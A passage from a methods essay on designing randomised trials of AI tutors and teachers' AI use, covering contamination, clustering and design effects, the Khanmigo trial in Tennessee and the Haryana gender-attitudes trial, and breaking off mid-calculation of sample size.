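The planned definition of a complier could lead to an overestimate of the time compliers saved. To count as a complier, a teacher in the ChatGPT group had to get at least six of eight questions right in a quiz on the guide and be among the 60% who used ChatGPT for the largest share of lessons. If half the group met both conditions, dividing the 25.3-minute saving by 0.5 would give about 51 minutes for each complier. But teachers who just missed the cut-off also used ChatGPT. If the other half of the group saved 10 minutes each, the compliers actually saved about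 41 minutes, and the 51-minute estimate wrongly includes time their colleagues saved.

The plan also counts control teachers as compliant if they used no AI. A control teacher who never used AI and a treatment teacher who used ChatGPT heavily could therefore both have a compliance score of 1. Estimating the effect of using AI requires a measure that means the same thing in both groups, such as the share of lessons planned with AI. An AI tutoring trial could collect this by asking every teacher one question a week.

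### Abstaining controls and business as usual

NFER asked the control group not to use AI because this resembled ordinary lesson planning before ChatGPT's release. The researchers acknowledged that it was not business as usual for teachers in general in 2024. It was close to usual for the teachers they recruited, however, because few of them had been planning with AI. In this trial, the effect of using AI rather than no AI was therefore probably similar to the effect of adding ChatGPT to existing practice. The two effects differ more as more teachers use AI on their own.

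Suppose that planning every lesson with AI would shift students' values scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and that less use has a proportionally smaller effect. Teachers whose school gives them an AI planning tool use AI for 60% of lessons. Teachers asked to abstain still use it for 5%. The expected difference is $0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.05) = 0.055$ standard deviations, and it depends only on how well the second group abstains. The table compares this with the expected difference when the control group carries on as usual.

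| Share of lessons that teachers plan with AI on their own | Difference from abstaining controls | Difference from business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 40% | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| 55% | 0.055 | 0.005 |

A head teacher deciding whether to buy the tool needs the right-hand column, and a ministry considering a ban on planning with AI needs the middle one.

As AI use becomes ordinary, results from teachers who are asked not to use it become harder to interpret. Someone who has planned with chatbots for three years may no longer have a set of worksheets to use instead. Asking that teacher to stop for ten weeks tests the effect of taking AI away, and the results could be worse than if the teacher had never used it. NFER gave the ChatGPT group five weeks to learn the tool before the period that counted for the main result, and a future trial could give abstaining teachers the same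 time to adjust.

An AI tutoring trial also has to apply the same rule about teachers' own AI use in both groups. If only the control teachers give up AI, the comparison combines the effect of the tutor with the effect of teachers' AI use. Asking every teacher to abstain lets the trial measure the tutor's effect alone, but in schools unlike most real ones. If no teacher's AI use is restricted, the trial measures the tutor's effect in schools as they are, provided that getting the tutor does not change how teachers use AI.

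Control teachers in the Turkish trial were free to use other AI tools. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth found that giving teachers the trial's AI assistant lowered students' motivation by 0.11 standard deviations. Sungu told The Hechinger Report that the comparison might understate the risks of relying heavily on AI-generated materials, presumably because some control teachers were using AI too.

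The fall in motivation was larger among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the experiment. Simple dilution should have made the effect small for this group, because heavy users in the control group presumably kept using AI, leaving little difference in exposure. Perhaps these teachers took up the new assistant more eagerly, or the assistant made it easier for them to hand over whole tasks. Either would mean that prior use is a poor guide to how much a trial changes what students receive.

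### From a teacher's chatbot to a student's values

Teachers who use AI could influence students' values through the examples and texts they choose. An English teacher who asks a chatbot for a short story about courage may get one about standing up to a crowd or one about loyalty to a friend. In a lesson on a disputed topic, such as whether rich countries should admit more refugees, a chatbot's outline determines which arguments students encounter and which one comes last. If a teacher uses a chatbot to comment on essays, students may learn to give both sides or to argue harder, depending on which gets praised.

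None of this can happen unless AI changes what the teacher brings to class and that change affects students. The two trials tested only parts of this chain.

| Step | English trial | Turkish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers use AI to make materials | Yes, for about a third of lessons | Yes, their main use |
| The materials differ from what teachers would otherwise use | No difference found in quality; values content not assessed | Not examined |
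| Teachers pass the output on with little change | Teachers rarely refined their prompts | Median of two prompts per conversation |
| Students respond differently | Effect on pupils not tested | Lower motivation |
| Students' values change | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence on the third step is indirect. Kirschner quotes the Turkish researchers' conclusion that teachers typically accepted the assistant's output with little revision. But the number of prompts measures only activity inside the chat, and a teacher can copy a worksheet from the chat after one prompt and spend twenty minutes rewriting it.

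In the experiment with slanted chatbots, adults tended to adopt the chatbot's political slant. That result is relevant to the fourth step, but those adults used the chatbot themselves, whereas students get a chatbot's suggestions through a teacher, who may remove a slant or lend it authority.

The Turkish trial suggests that the effect of AI depends on the teacher. Access to the assistant reduced achievement by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183 among students of teachers whose classes had lower marks before the experiment. It did not reliably harm students of stronger teachers. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones are more likely to use it unedited. If so, any influence on values might also be strongest where teachers edit least. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so this remains a guess.

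AI could also affect values by displacing what teachers would otherwise say. Sungu attributes the fall in motivation to teachers losing their personal voice when they use AI-generated material. For example, a teacher who opens a lesson on evidence with a story about her own mistake also teaches students to admit mistakes. If she replaces the story with a generated example, students lose that lesson, even if the example carries no message. A study that looked only for bias in AI-written materials would miss this effect.

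The English trial also covered only science. NFER notes that it left out English, geography and history, among other subjects. Teachers of those subjects choose more of the stories and arguments through which students encounter moral questions. The Turkish trial measured motivation rather than values.

### When students or teachers belong to both groups

In Turkey the researchers randomised teachers, not schools, and analysed more than 14,000 ratings or results from 2,816 students, about five courses each. Many students therefore probably had some teachers with the assistant and some without. This design can work for course ratings, because a student can find history dull and biology interesting, but not for general values such as honesty. A student has one set of views about cheating, which all their teachers may have influenced, so there is no separate control score to compare.

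Even course ratings can affect each other. If the assistant makes history duller, students may rate biology higher by comparison, and the trial will overstate the harm.

In an AI tutoring trial, a teacher who teaches both a tutored class and a control class may use the tutor's methods with the control class too. If the tutor's full effect is 0.06 standard deviations and a third of it reaches the control class this way, the trial will measure an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

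Teachers can also spend time saved on one class on another. Teachers in the English trial often spent the minutes they saved on other teaching tasks, and most were using ChatGPT for only part of their timetable. If an AI tutor reduces a teacher's marking for one class, she may use the time to prepare better lessons for the control class. The control class then benefits even though none of the tutor's content reaches it.

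Sharing teachers has an advantage, though, because a teacher's skill and outlook can't explain a difference between that teacher's two classes. Suppose 20 teachers have two classes each, and students' scores are scaled to have a variance of 1. Class averages have a variance of 0.04 between teachers and another 0.04 between classes with the same teacher. If every teacher has one tutored and one control class, the variance of the estimated effect is $2 \times 0.04/20 = 0.004$. If ten teachers have two tutored classes and ten have two control classes, it is $2 \times (0.04 + 0.02)/10 = 0.012$. Keeping the groups separate therefore takes three times as many teachers for the same precision.

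On these figures, about 42% of the effect would have to reach the control classes before sharing teachers made the effect harder to detect. The estimate would be seriously wrong long before that. If 30% of the effect reached the control classes, the trial would report 0.042 instead of 0.06, and adding teachers would not correct the error.

Randomising whole grades, as in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, keeps each teacher who teaches only one grade in a single group. When teachers have to take classes in both groups, researchers can compare their control classes with the control classes of teachers who have no tutored class. If researchers choose at random which teachers get a tutored class, the difference between these two sets of control classes measures how much teachers carry over from their tutored classes.

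## Tennessee's Khanmigo trial: randomising grades within schools

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy built into its online lessons and exercises. From 2024 to 2026, two economists tested it in Hamilton County, Tennessee, by assigning it to some grades and not to others in the same schools. They measured mathematics, not values, but they also recorded how much students used the tutor, who taught each student and how students moved between the groups. Their trial therefore shows which kinds of contamination this design can prevent.

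Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, analysed 18 middle schools over two school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades for treatment. Each grade in each school was one cluster, for a total of 53 (28 treated and 25 control). The students were behind in mathematics and attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. In treated grades, students spent the session practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions but not answers.

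Control grades continued their usual remedial sessions. In these sessions, four schools used only practice software, four used none, and ten combined it with teaching or worksheets. The software, such as Waggle and IXL, had no chatbot.

Treated students gained 1.26 national percentile ranks more per term on the district's standard mathematics test, with a standard error of 0.60. Over a school year the effect was about 0.06 standard deviations. The result is on the border of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.039 by the usual method and 0.051 by one better suited to a modest number of clusters.

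This is the effect of the whole package, including Khan Academy practice and the AI tutor. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found similar gains per hour of practice, so the AI tutor may have added little or nothing.

### A tutor that students rarely used

Of the treated students, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that an engaged student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

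The 563 treated students with detailed message records in the second year sent 94,485 messages during exercises, or about 168 each. Most were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Only about 24 messages per student contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and about 16 per student were off-task, such as requests for jokes or essays.

A few hundred short exchanges about fractions and angles give a tutor little opportunity to change anyone's values. So even with an uncontaminated control group, a values survey in this trial would have compared groups that differed only slightly in their exposure to influence on their values.

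The contrast also shrank because treated students left the remedial mathematics sessions when their scores improved. By the last term, 39% of the treated group had left. Oreopoulos and Low still counted them in that group. Dropping them would have removed the treated students who had improved most and made the programme look less effective than it was.

### What the logs can and cannot show

Control students averaged 0.012 Khanmigo chats a week each, or about one every 83 weeks, compared with 1.7 a week for treated students. Crossover to the assigned tutor was therefore negligible.

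A few students can still be heavy users when the average is this low. According to the trial's registered plan, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the handful of control students who were active on Khan Academy in the second year spent about as much time on it as the active treated students did.

The larger gap in the records is students' use of other chatbots. A control student who asked ChatGPT for help every evening would have no chats in the Khanmigo logs. The researchers did not report students' use of other AI in either group, and surveys suggest that many American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding Khanmigo to whatever AI students already use, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

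### Shared teachers and schools

In most of the schools, no teacher led remedial mathematics in both a treated and a control grade. This limited the most direct way teachers could contaminate the control group.

The grades still shared a principal, a building and the staff outside mathematics. This probably matters little for a mathematics test but would matter more for values, because an English teacher or school counsellor who works with every grade may influence students' views on honesty more than the person who supervises mathematics practice. If the tutor's arrival prompted the principal to hold an assembly on honest use of AI, both groups would attend, and the trial would miss the assembly's effect.

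Staff can also change who is in each group after randomisation, and the researchers excluded one of their twenty schools for this reason. According to the registered plan, the school's treated sixth grade took in extra students partway through because a teacher thought the platform worked efficiently. When the researchers reconstructed the original groups and included the school again, the estimate rose only from 0.040 to 0.043 standard deviations per term.

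They left out another school because it had no working remedial programme. A third took part in the first year but was due to close, and in the second year all its students got access to the programme. This left the school without a control group, so the researchers dropped its second-year results.

### Students who moved up a grade

The researchers randomised grades once and kept the assignments for both years, but the students moved up a grade in between. If a school's sixth grade had the tutor and its seventh and eighth grades did not, its seventh grade in the second year would be a control grade full of students who had used the tutor the year before. Across the trial, a quarter of the second-year control group had been in a treated grade in the first year.

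This is contamination even if none of these students opened Khanmigo again. For mathematics, the researchers reduced the problem by adjusting for each student's score at the start of the year, which included anything the student had learned earlier. The remaining risk is that earlier tutoring changes how fast students learn later.

The carry-over could be larger for values, since values are by definition lasting. Its effect on the estimate depends on how many treated students had also used the tutor before. According to the plan, 219 of the 908 treated students in the second year (about 24%) had done so, as counted with one term still to go. The two groups may therefore have had similar histories of using the tutor.

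Suppose that a year with the tutor permanently raises a values score by 0.06 standard deviations, and that a quarter of each group had it the year before. If a second year adds another 0.06, the treated group averages 0.075 and the control group 0.015. The difference is 0.06, the true effect of one year of tutoring. If a second year adds nothing, because the first has already changed students as much as it can, the treated group averages 0.06 and the difference falls to 0.045. Adjusting for scores at the start of the year doesn't help in this case, because a quarter of the treated group won't change any further.

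The mathematics results point towards the second pattern. In the second year, students new to the programme gained 0.219 standard deviations more than students who had never had it, while students in their second year of the programme gained only 0.093 more. The comparison covers 1,030 students who needed remedial mathematics in both years and had a score at the end of the second. Oreopoulos and Low treat it as exploratory because these students are not typical of the rest.

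Researchers could avoid the problem by letting the assignment follow the students, so that a class entering sixth grade with the tutor keeps it until the end of eighth. But then a seventh-grade teacher might have a tutored class one year and a control class the next, and could carry methods from one to the other. Fixing the assignment by grade keeps the teachers separate but mixes the students' histories, which is probably the bigger concern in a study of values that runs over several years.

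### A test for spillover between grades

Siblings, team-mates and friends on the school bus can talk across grades. To look for spillover, the researchers compared control students in schools with two treated grades with those in schools with only one. If the programme's effects spread between grades, control students should do better in the schools with two.

To test for spillover, the researchers regressed control students' end-of-term percentile ranks on the share of grades treated in their school, adjusting for earlier scores, background, grade and term. The coefficient was −3.6, with a standard error of 3.1. The share was usually one third or two thirds, so the estimate implies that control students scored about 1.2 percentile ranks lower in schools with one more treated grade. The difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers say they found no sign of spillover but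 had little power to detect it.

The 95% confidence interval for the spillover effect of one more treated grade runs from a loss of about 3.2 ranks to a gain of about 0.8, which is almost two thirds of the programme's measured direct effect of 1.26. The test had an 80% chance of detecting spillover only if the true effect was about 2.9 ranks or more per additional treated grade, more than twice the direct effect.

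Even this is probably too optimistic. The treated share varies only between schools. With 28 treated grades in 18 schools, ten schools had two and eight had one, so the test in effect compares eight schools with ten. But the researchers calculated its standard error as if grades in the same school were independent. The paper also lists 38 clusters for this test, although the design has only 25 control grades, and does not explain the difference.

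Another weakness is that every school had at least one treated grade. If one treated grade is enough to spread the tutor's ideas through the whole school, and a second adds nothing, control students in all 18 schools are affected equally and the coefficient is zero. A saturation design with some untreated schools could detect this contamination.

A negative coefficient is also a concern. If schools moved their best staff or their attention to the treated grades, control students would do worse, and the trial would overstate the programme's benefit. The estimate is too imprecise to support or rule out this explanation.

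Finally, the test concerns mathematics scores. A student who practises equations every day could easily convince a friend in another grade that asking a chatbot for the answer is cheating, or that everyone does it, without making that friend any better at equations. Spillover in values could therefore be substantial even in a school with no spillover in mathematics.

### A second AI experiment in the same district

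Hamilton County also hosted a shorter AI experiment during the last term of the Khanmigo trial. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested their own mathematics platform, NUMI, in 20 schools. Students practised on it in one class period between 23 and 27 March 2026 and took a short test the following week. Both weeks fell within the Khanmigo trial's last protected period of remedial sessions, which ran from 9 February to 10 April.

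The two studies almost certainly shared students as well. NUMI involved 6,997 students in the same three grades, during regular mathematics classes, and every student was meant to take part. Neither paper reports how many students were in both. About half of NUMI's students got its AI tutor, so up to half of the Khanmigo control group may have used an AI tutor at school that spring, and the Khanmigo logs would not show it.

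The overlap between the NUMI and Khanmigo trials probably did little harm. It lasted one class period of about 50 minutes, and NUMI randomised students individually without regard to their Khanmigo assignment, so it should have reached about half of each group. Longer use would be a bigger problem. The NUMI trial's registry entry (Liut and Oreopoulos, 2026, *NUMI*) describes weekly assignments for grades 4 to 9, and the *NUMI* page of J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, proposes a new draw every trimester. If the district did this, control students in a later tutoring trial could have regular AI exposure through their own school.

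NUMI also shows when researchers can randomise individuals in the same classroom. Students worked silently with headphones, and teachers were not to help with the mathematics, so there was little chance of contamination during the session. The students without AI used the same platform and could read worked solutions. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, 40.2% of those with AI and 37.0% of those without it later got the main practised question right (p = 0.065).

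The design has another protection against home chatbot use. Each student practised one of two topics, chosen at random, and was later tested on both. The main outcome in the analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), is each student's score on the practised topic minus their score on the other. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework may do better on both topics, and the subtraction removes most of that advantage. This method can't be used in a study of honesty or effort, because there would be no separate control score to subtract.

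### What clustering costs

Randomising whole grades keeps classmates in the same group, but it makes each student's answer less informative. Students in a grade share teachers, neighbourhoods and events, so their scores tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters rather than within them.

Suppose that scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and that a share $\rho$ of it, the ICC, lies between clusters. The average score of $m$ students from one cluster has two sources of error. The part that the cluster has in common, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, is the same for every student and does not average out. The individual part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, shrinks as $m$ grows. Together they give

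$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For $m$ unrelated students the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the sample size needed for a given precision:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}$$

In the registered plan for the Khanmigo trial, the ICC of mathematics scores is 0.095 and the typical cluster has 46 observations, each of one student in one term. Before any adjustment for earlier scores, the design effect is therefore $1 + 45 \times 0.095$, or about 5.3, so the 46 observations carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

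More students per grade would improve precision very little. With 1,000 observations in each cluster instead of 46, the variance of the cluster average would fall from about $0.115\sigma^2$ to $0.096\sigma^2$, because the variation shared by students in the same cluster would remain. Precision depends mostly on the number of clusters, and Hamilton County has a limited number of middle schools.

In their plan, Oreopoulos and Low calculated that, after adjustment for earlier scores, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.83 percentile ranks, or 0.16 standard deviations. They dated the plan 13 May 2026, when four of the five terms were over, so these figures describe data they already had. The effect they later reported was a third of that size. They could just detect it, because the standard error was less than half what the plan implied. One likely reason for the smaller error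 is that they compared grades in the same school, which removes differences between schools.

### Is clustering worth it?

The alternative is to randomise students individually and accept some contamination. If contact between the groups removes a share $c$ of the difference between them, the sample has to grow by $1/(1-c)^2$. Clustering multiplies it by the design effect instead. If clustering removes this contamination completely, the two designs need the same sample when

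$$\frac{1}{(1-c)^2} = 5.3, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{5.3}} \approx 0.56$$

Individual randomisation therefore has more power, on the plan's figures, unless contamination removes more than 56% of the effect. The table compares the two designs for a true effect of 0.06 standard deviations, with sample sizes relative to an individually randomised trial with no contamination.

| Share of the effect lost, $c$ | Sample needed, individuals | Sample needed, clusters | Effect measured, individuals | Effect measured, clusters |
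|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2 times | 5.3 times | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 times | 5.3 times | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 0.70 | 11.1 times | 5.3 times | 0.018 | 0.060 |

Researchers disagree about how to handle this trade-off. Many recommend randomising clusters whenever contamination seems likely. Torgerson argued in 2001 that medical researchers often do better to randomise individuals and recruit more of them. In *The Implications of "Contamination" for Experimental Design in Education* (2011), Christopher Rhoads similarly found that randomising individuals within clusters in school trials often gives more power than randomising whole clusters, even when contamination reduces the effect considerably.

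The middle columns of the table support Torgerson and Rhoads, but the last two show that contamination also makes the effect look smaller, which their argument leaves out. Power is the chance of detecting an effect, and an individually randomised trial with $c = 0.30$ can detect one with far fewer students. However many take part, though, its estimate will be 0.042 instead of 0.060. Dividing by $1-c$ would correct this, but researchers studying values would seldom know how far students' views had passed between the groups.

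How much the bias matters depends on the size of the trial. With effects as small as 0.06, chance error is usually the larger problem. At $c = 0.30$, the individually randomised trial would have a lower mean squared error until the study had about 53,000 observations. Torgerson's advice therefore looks right for a single district at this level of contamination. It is less suitable for a review that combines many trials, because averaging across studies reduces chance error but not a bias they share.

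The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumptions behind the design effect.

| Assumption | Sample for clusters, relative to individuals | Break-even $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's figures | 5.3 times | 0.56 |
| Clusters of 99 observations | 10.3 times | 0.69 |
| Each student counted twice, with scores correlated at 0.75 | 3.4 times | 0.46 |
| Adjustments reduce the ICC to 0.02 | 1.9 times | 0.27 |

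The plan's figure of 46 is a harmonic mean, which very small clusters pull down. Using the ordinary average, about 99, makes clustering appear to lose more precision. But the plan counts the same student once per term. Two scores from one student are strongly correlated however researchers randomise, so individual randomisation also has a design effect, which reduces its advantage. Adjusting for earlier scores and for the school can reduce the ICC, and the trial's small standard error suggests that something like this happened. With an ICC of 0.02, clustering would be worth the lost precision once contamination removed more than 27% of the effect.

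A values study needs an ICC for values, because attitudes can have a different ICC from mathematics scores. The likely value of $c$ is even less certain. In New Jersey's anti-conflict trial, having a friend who participated affected whether students wore a wristband about half as much as participating did. If every control student had such a friend, $c$ would be about 0.5. That is below the break-even point using the plan's figures, but above it if adjustments reduce the ICC to 0.02.

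A school board that plans to give every student the tutor may still prefer to randomise whole grades, because comparing whole grades captures the full influence of tutored classmates on one another.

### Why clustering does not help with home use

These calculations concern contamination that passes between students or through their teachers. Clustering does not prevent contamination from a chatbot that students in both groups already use at home, because they will use it whether the researchers randomise students, grades, schools or districts.

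In the earlier example, home use cuts the exposure contrast to 0.3, which reduces an effect of 0.20 standard deviations to a difference of 0.06. If the researchers randomise individuals and spillover between classmates removes a third of that difference, they will measure 0.04. Randomising grades can restore the estimate to 0.06 but not to 0.20, because home use causes the remaining loss of 0.14.

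The smaller contrast requires about 11 times the sample of an individually randomised comparison of full exposure with none, and a design effect of 5.3 raises that to about 59 times. Home use multiplies the required sample by the same factor of 11 in both designs, so it does not change the break-even point.

Clustering can even make home use harder to handle. Randomising thousands of students individually would make home use nearly equal in the two groups, but with 53 clusters the groups may differ by chance. In the Khanmigo trial, more of the treated clusters were, by chance, in the higher grades, and older students may well use chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for grade when they compared scores. A values study would need to do the same and also ask both groups about home use before the tutoring began, since eighth graders in different schools can have very different habits.

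## Haryana's gender-attitudes trial: randomising whole schools to measure values

In the Khanmigo trial, treated and control grades shared a principal, a building and most of their teachers. Assigning whole schools to treatment or control removes those links. The economists Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran did this in Haryana, a state in northern India, to test whether classroom discussions could change adolescents' views on the roles and rights of women. The programme did not involve AI, but it aimed to change values, and students can usually tell which answers such a programme favours. The researchers had to deal with this problem, which does not arise with a mathematics test.

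### The programme and its results

The human rights organisation Breakthrough ran the programme from April 2014 until late 2016. Its staff visited each school every two or three weeks for a 45-minute session on subjects such as stereotypes, discrimination and how to negotiate. The 28 sessions totalled 21 hours. Students could also join a club, where they signed pledges and received caps and badges.

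Jayachandran, Jain and Dhar (2018) studied 314 government schools in four districts for *Impacts of Breakthrough's school-based gender attitude change programme in Haryana, India*. They randomly assigned 150 to the programme and 164 to carry on as usual. Before the programme began, they surveyed 14,810 students in grades 6 and 7, about 47 per school. They reached 94% of these students again between November 2016 and April 2017, just after the programme ended.

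The main outcome was an index of about 18 survey items. Students said, for example, whether wives should be less educated than their husbands, and whether daughters should have a similar right to sons to inherit property. The researchers scored each answer as supporting gender equality or not, and took a weighted average. Some items paired two questions, so that a student who thought girls should cover their mouths when they laugh counted as holding an unequal view only if the student didn't think the same of boys.

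*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) reports that the programme made students' attitudes more supportive of gender equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to converting 16% of regressive attitudes. The effects were still present in a survey two years after the programme ended. The 2018 report had put the initial effect on attitudes at 0.26 standard deviations, so the size of the estimate depends partly on choices in the analysis.

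Students in programme schools also reported treating the sexes more equally in their behaviour, such as by mixing more with the opposite sex. Some of these changes were larger among boys, and Jayachandran and colleagues suggest that girls faced barriers to acting on their new views. At the first follow-up, the programme had no detectable effect on girls' aspirations, such as how far they hoped to study.

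### Why the researchers assigned schools

Breakthrough trained teachers, agreed a yearly plan of activities with each principal and opened its clubs to every student in the chosen grades. It could hardly have kept all this from half of a class, and even if it had, classmates would have talked about it. *Evaluating a School-Based Gender Sensitization Program in India*, an analysis of survey data from the same 314 schools, found that children whose parent held a discriminatory view were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to hold it too. The link with classmates' average attitudes was of similar size. That is strong enough to make randomising individual students a poor choice, though it doesn't prove that classmates influence each other, because they also share a village and teachers.

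The researchers also randomly picked one school from each village that had several suitable ones, and they counted adjacent schools as one. This reduced the number of friends and siblings in different groups.

The programme could still have influenced control students in other ways. Breakthrough briefed district education officials, who also dealt with control schools. The programme included a media campaign, which could have reached control students too. About a quarter of the students at the first follow-up had changed schools or dropped out, and any who moved from a programme school to a control school took what they had learned with them. If this exposure made control students more supportive of equality, the 0.18 understates the programme's effect.

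The researchers wrote two analysis plans, the first of which was Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2016), *Pre-Analysis Plan for "Evaluation of Breakthrough school-based gender sensitization campaign"*. Neither plan includes a test for spillover between schools or a survey of siblings. The researchers interviewed 5,483 parents before the programme but not at either follow-up, so the trial can't show whether girls who changed their views on marriage also changed their mothers' views.

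### When students know the favoured answer

A boy who has attended 28 sessions in favour of equality knows what to say when an interviewer asks whether men should have the final word at home. He may agree with the programme or only want to please the interviewer. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others approve of, affects many surveys. It doesn't distort a comparison if both groups exaggerate equally, but here the programme taught only one group which answer to give.

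The measured difference between the groups is the programme's true effect on treated students, minus any spillover to controls, plus any extra exaggeration by treated students. Very different combinations of these can produce the 0.18 standard deviations measured in Haryana. The figures below are hypothetical and in the same unit.

| True effect on treated students | Spillover to controls | Extra exaggeration by treated students | Measured difference |
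|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

In the second row, nobody's values have changed, and the whole measured effect comes from students giving polite answers. In the last row, exaggeration exactly offsets spillover, so the estimate is correct by chance and doesn't reveal the contamination. The same could happen in an AI tutoring trial. If home chatbot use cuts a difference of 0.10 to 0.05, and tutored students exaggerate by 0.05, the researchers will measure 0.10 and may conclude that home use didn't matter.

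Exaggeration can also look like spillover, because a control student who hears about the survey from a friend may start giving the favoured answers without having changed her mind.

At the start, as one of several checks, the Haryana researchers gave students a short version of the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which asks about small faults that almost everyone has. Students who deny them all probably tend to give approved answers, so if the programme changed students' answers but not their attitudes, its effect should be largest among them. But this check can miss a bias that the programme itself creates, because a normally frank student may still repeat what a club leader has taught her.

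About half the students also took an Implicit Association Test, a computer task in which they matched pictures of boys and girls with good and bad characteristics. Dhar and colleagues chose it because it is not subject to the same bias as a survey, although they note that it measures something different from explicit attitudes. For example, a boy may link girls with good characteristics and still think girls should marry young.

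A year after the programme, the researchers watched 12,972 students take part in classroom activities at 197 mixed schools, to see how comfortable boys and girls were with each other and whether they believed in girls' competence. Observing behaviour avoids relying on self-reports, but whole classes took part, including students from outside the original sample. The results therefore combine the programme's effect on participants with its spillover, if any, to the other students.

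The second follow-up included two actions that took students some effort. Girls could apply for a scholarship, and all students could support a petition against dowry, the payments that a bride's family makes to the groom's. To support the petition, students had to phone a number the next day or later, when no interviewer was watching. Dhar and colleagues report weak evidence that the programme affected these two measures.

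This leaves some doubt about how much of the 0.18 is a change in values. Politeness alone probably doesn't explain it, because it should have faded in the two years after Breakthrough's staff left. But students can remember for years which answer was expected, and the measures least open to exaggeration gave the least support. Those measures can also miss a real change in values, since a girl may want the scholarship but have parents who refuse to sign the form, and a boy may oppose dowry but not bother to call.

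### Asking without exposing the student

The researchers planned a list experiment to ask boys about sexual harassment. A random half of the boys would see four harmless statements, such as "I have made new friends", and the other half would see the same four plus one admitting to harassment. Each boy would say only how many statements were true of him, so interviewers could not tell whether he had admitted to harassment. If the first group averaged 2.0 true statements and the second 2.2, the estimate would be that about 20% of the boys had harassed a girl.

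This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If half the boys agree with each harmless statement, independently of the others, the count has a variance of 1.00 in the first group and 1.16 in the second. With $n$ boys split equally, the variance of the estimate is $(1.00 + 1.16)/(n/2) = 4.32/n$. Asking directly and getting honest answers would give a variance of $0.16/n$, so the list needs 27 times as many boys for the same precision. Researchers can reduce the variance by choosing statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, as long as few boys agree with none or all of the statements on their list.

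Researchers running an AI tutoring trial could use a list experiment to measure copying from a chatbot, which students in both groups have reason to hide. It would show what share of each group copies but not which students do, so researchers could not use it to adjust an individual student's score for chatbot use at home.

### When a question changes its meaning

Honest answers can also be misleading. Dhar and colleagues expected the programme to reduce harassment, if it had any effect, but warned that girls in programme schools might report more harassment because they had become more aware of it.

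A programme that reduces harassment can appear to increase it if girls also become more likely to recognise and report it. For example, if 40% of girls in control schools experience harassment and half of them recognise and report it, the survey shows 20%. If the programme reduces harassment to 30% but 80% of those girls report it, the survey shows 24%. The 2016 plan included questions about teasing and harassment in the main behaviour index, where increased reporting could lower the whole score. The plan for the second follow-up treats harassment as a separate outcome.

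The meaning of "cheating" could change in the same way. A tutor that insists students try the work themselves may teach a student that pasting in a chatbot's answer is cheating. When a survey asks how often she cheats, she counts the paragraph she pasted last week, while a control student who pastes every evening answers "never". The tutored group then looks less honest because its standards have risen. If she has also convinced a friend in the control group that pasting is cheating, the friend reports more cheating too, and the false difference between the groups shrinks.

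Questions about specific acts are less prone to this problem. One of the short scenarios in the Haryana survey asked students which child they would send to town for further study if they were head of the family. An AI trial could describe a student who copies two paragraphs from a chatbot without saying so, and ask whether that is acceptable. All students would then be judging the same act, though tutored students may still know which judgement the school prefers.

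### How many schools does a values trial need?

Assigning whole schools reduces precision, as assigning grades did in Tennessee, by an amount that depends on the ICC. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, by Parker, Nunns and colleagues, estimated ICCs for pupils' social-emotional functioning from five British studies. Dong, Reinke and colleagues (2016) estimated them for social and behavioural outcomes among children from kindergarten to grade 5. These outcomes are related to values but not the same, and ICCs can differ by outcome, by country, and between pupils' answers and teachers' ratings.

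The Haryana trial's planning figures are closer to what a values trial needs. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that they needed 296 schools to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations at the 5% level, with 44 students per school and 10% of them lost by the follow-up. They don't state an intraclass correlation (ICC), but if the groups were equal in size and the calculation didn't adjust for earlier answers, these figures imply that they assumed an ICC of about 0.07, which is not a measured value.

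The number of schools needed in each group is

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect in standard deviations, $\rho$ is the ICC and $m$ is the number of students per school who complete the final survey. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The term in brackets is the design effect divided by $m$.

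Take an ICC of 0.07 and 40 students per school. If control students have no exposure to AI and tutored students have full exposure, $\delta$ is 0.10 and

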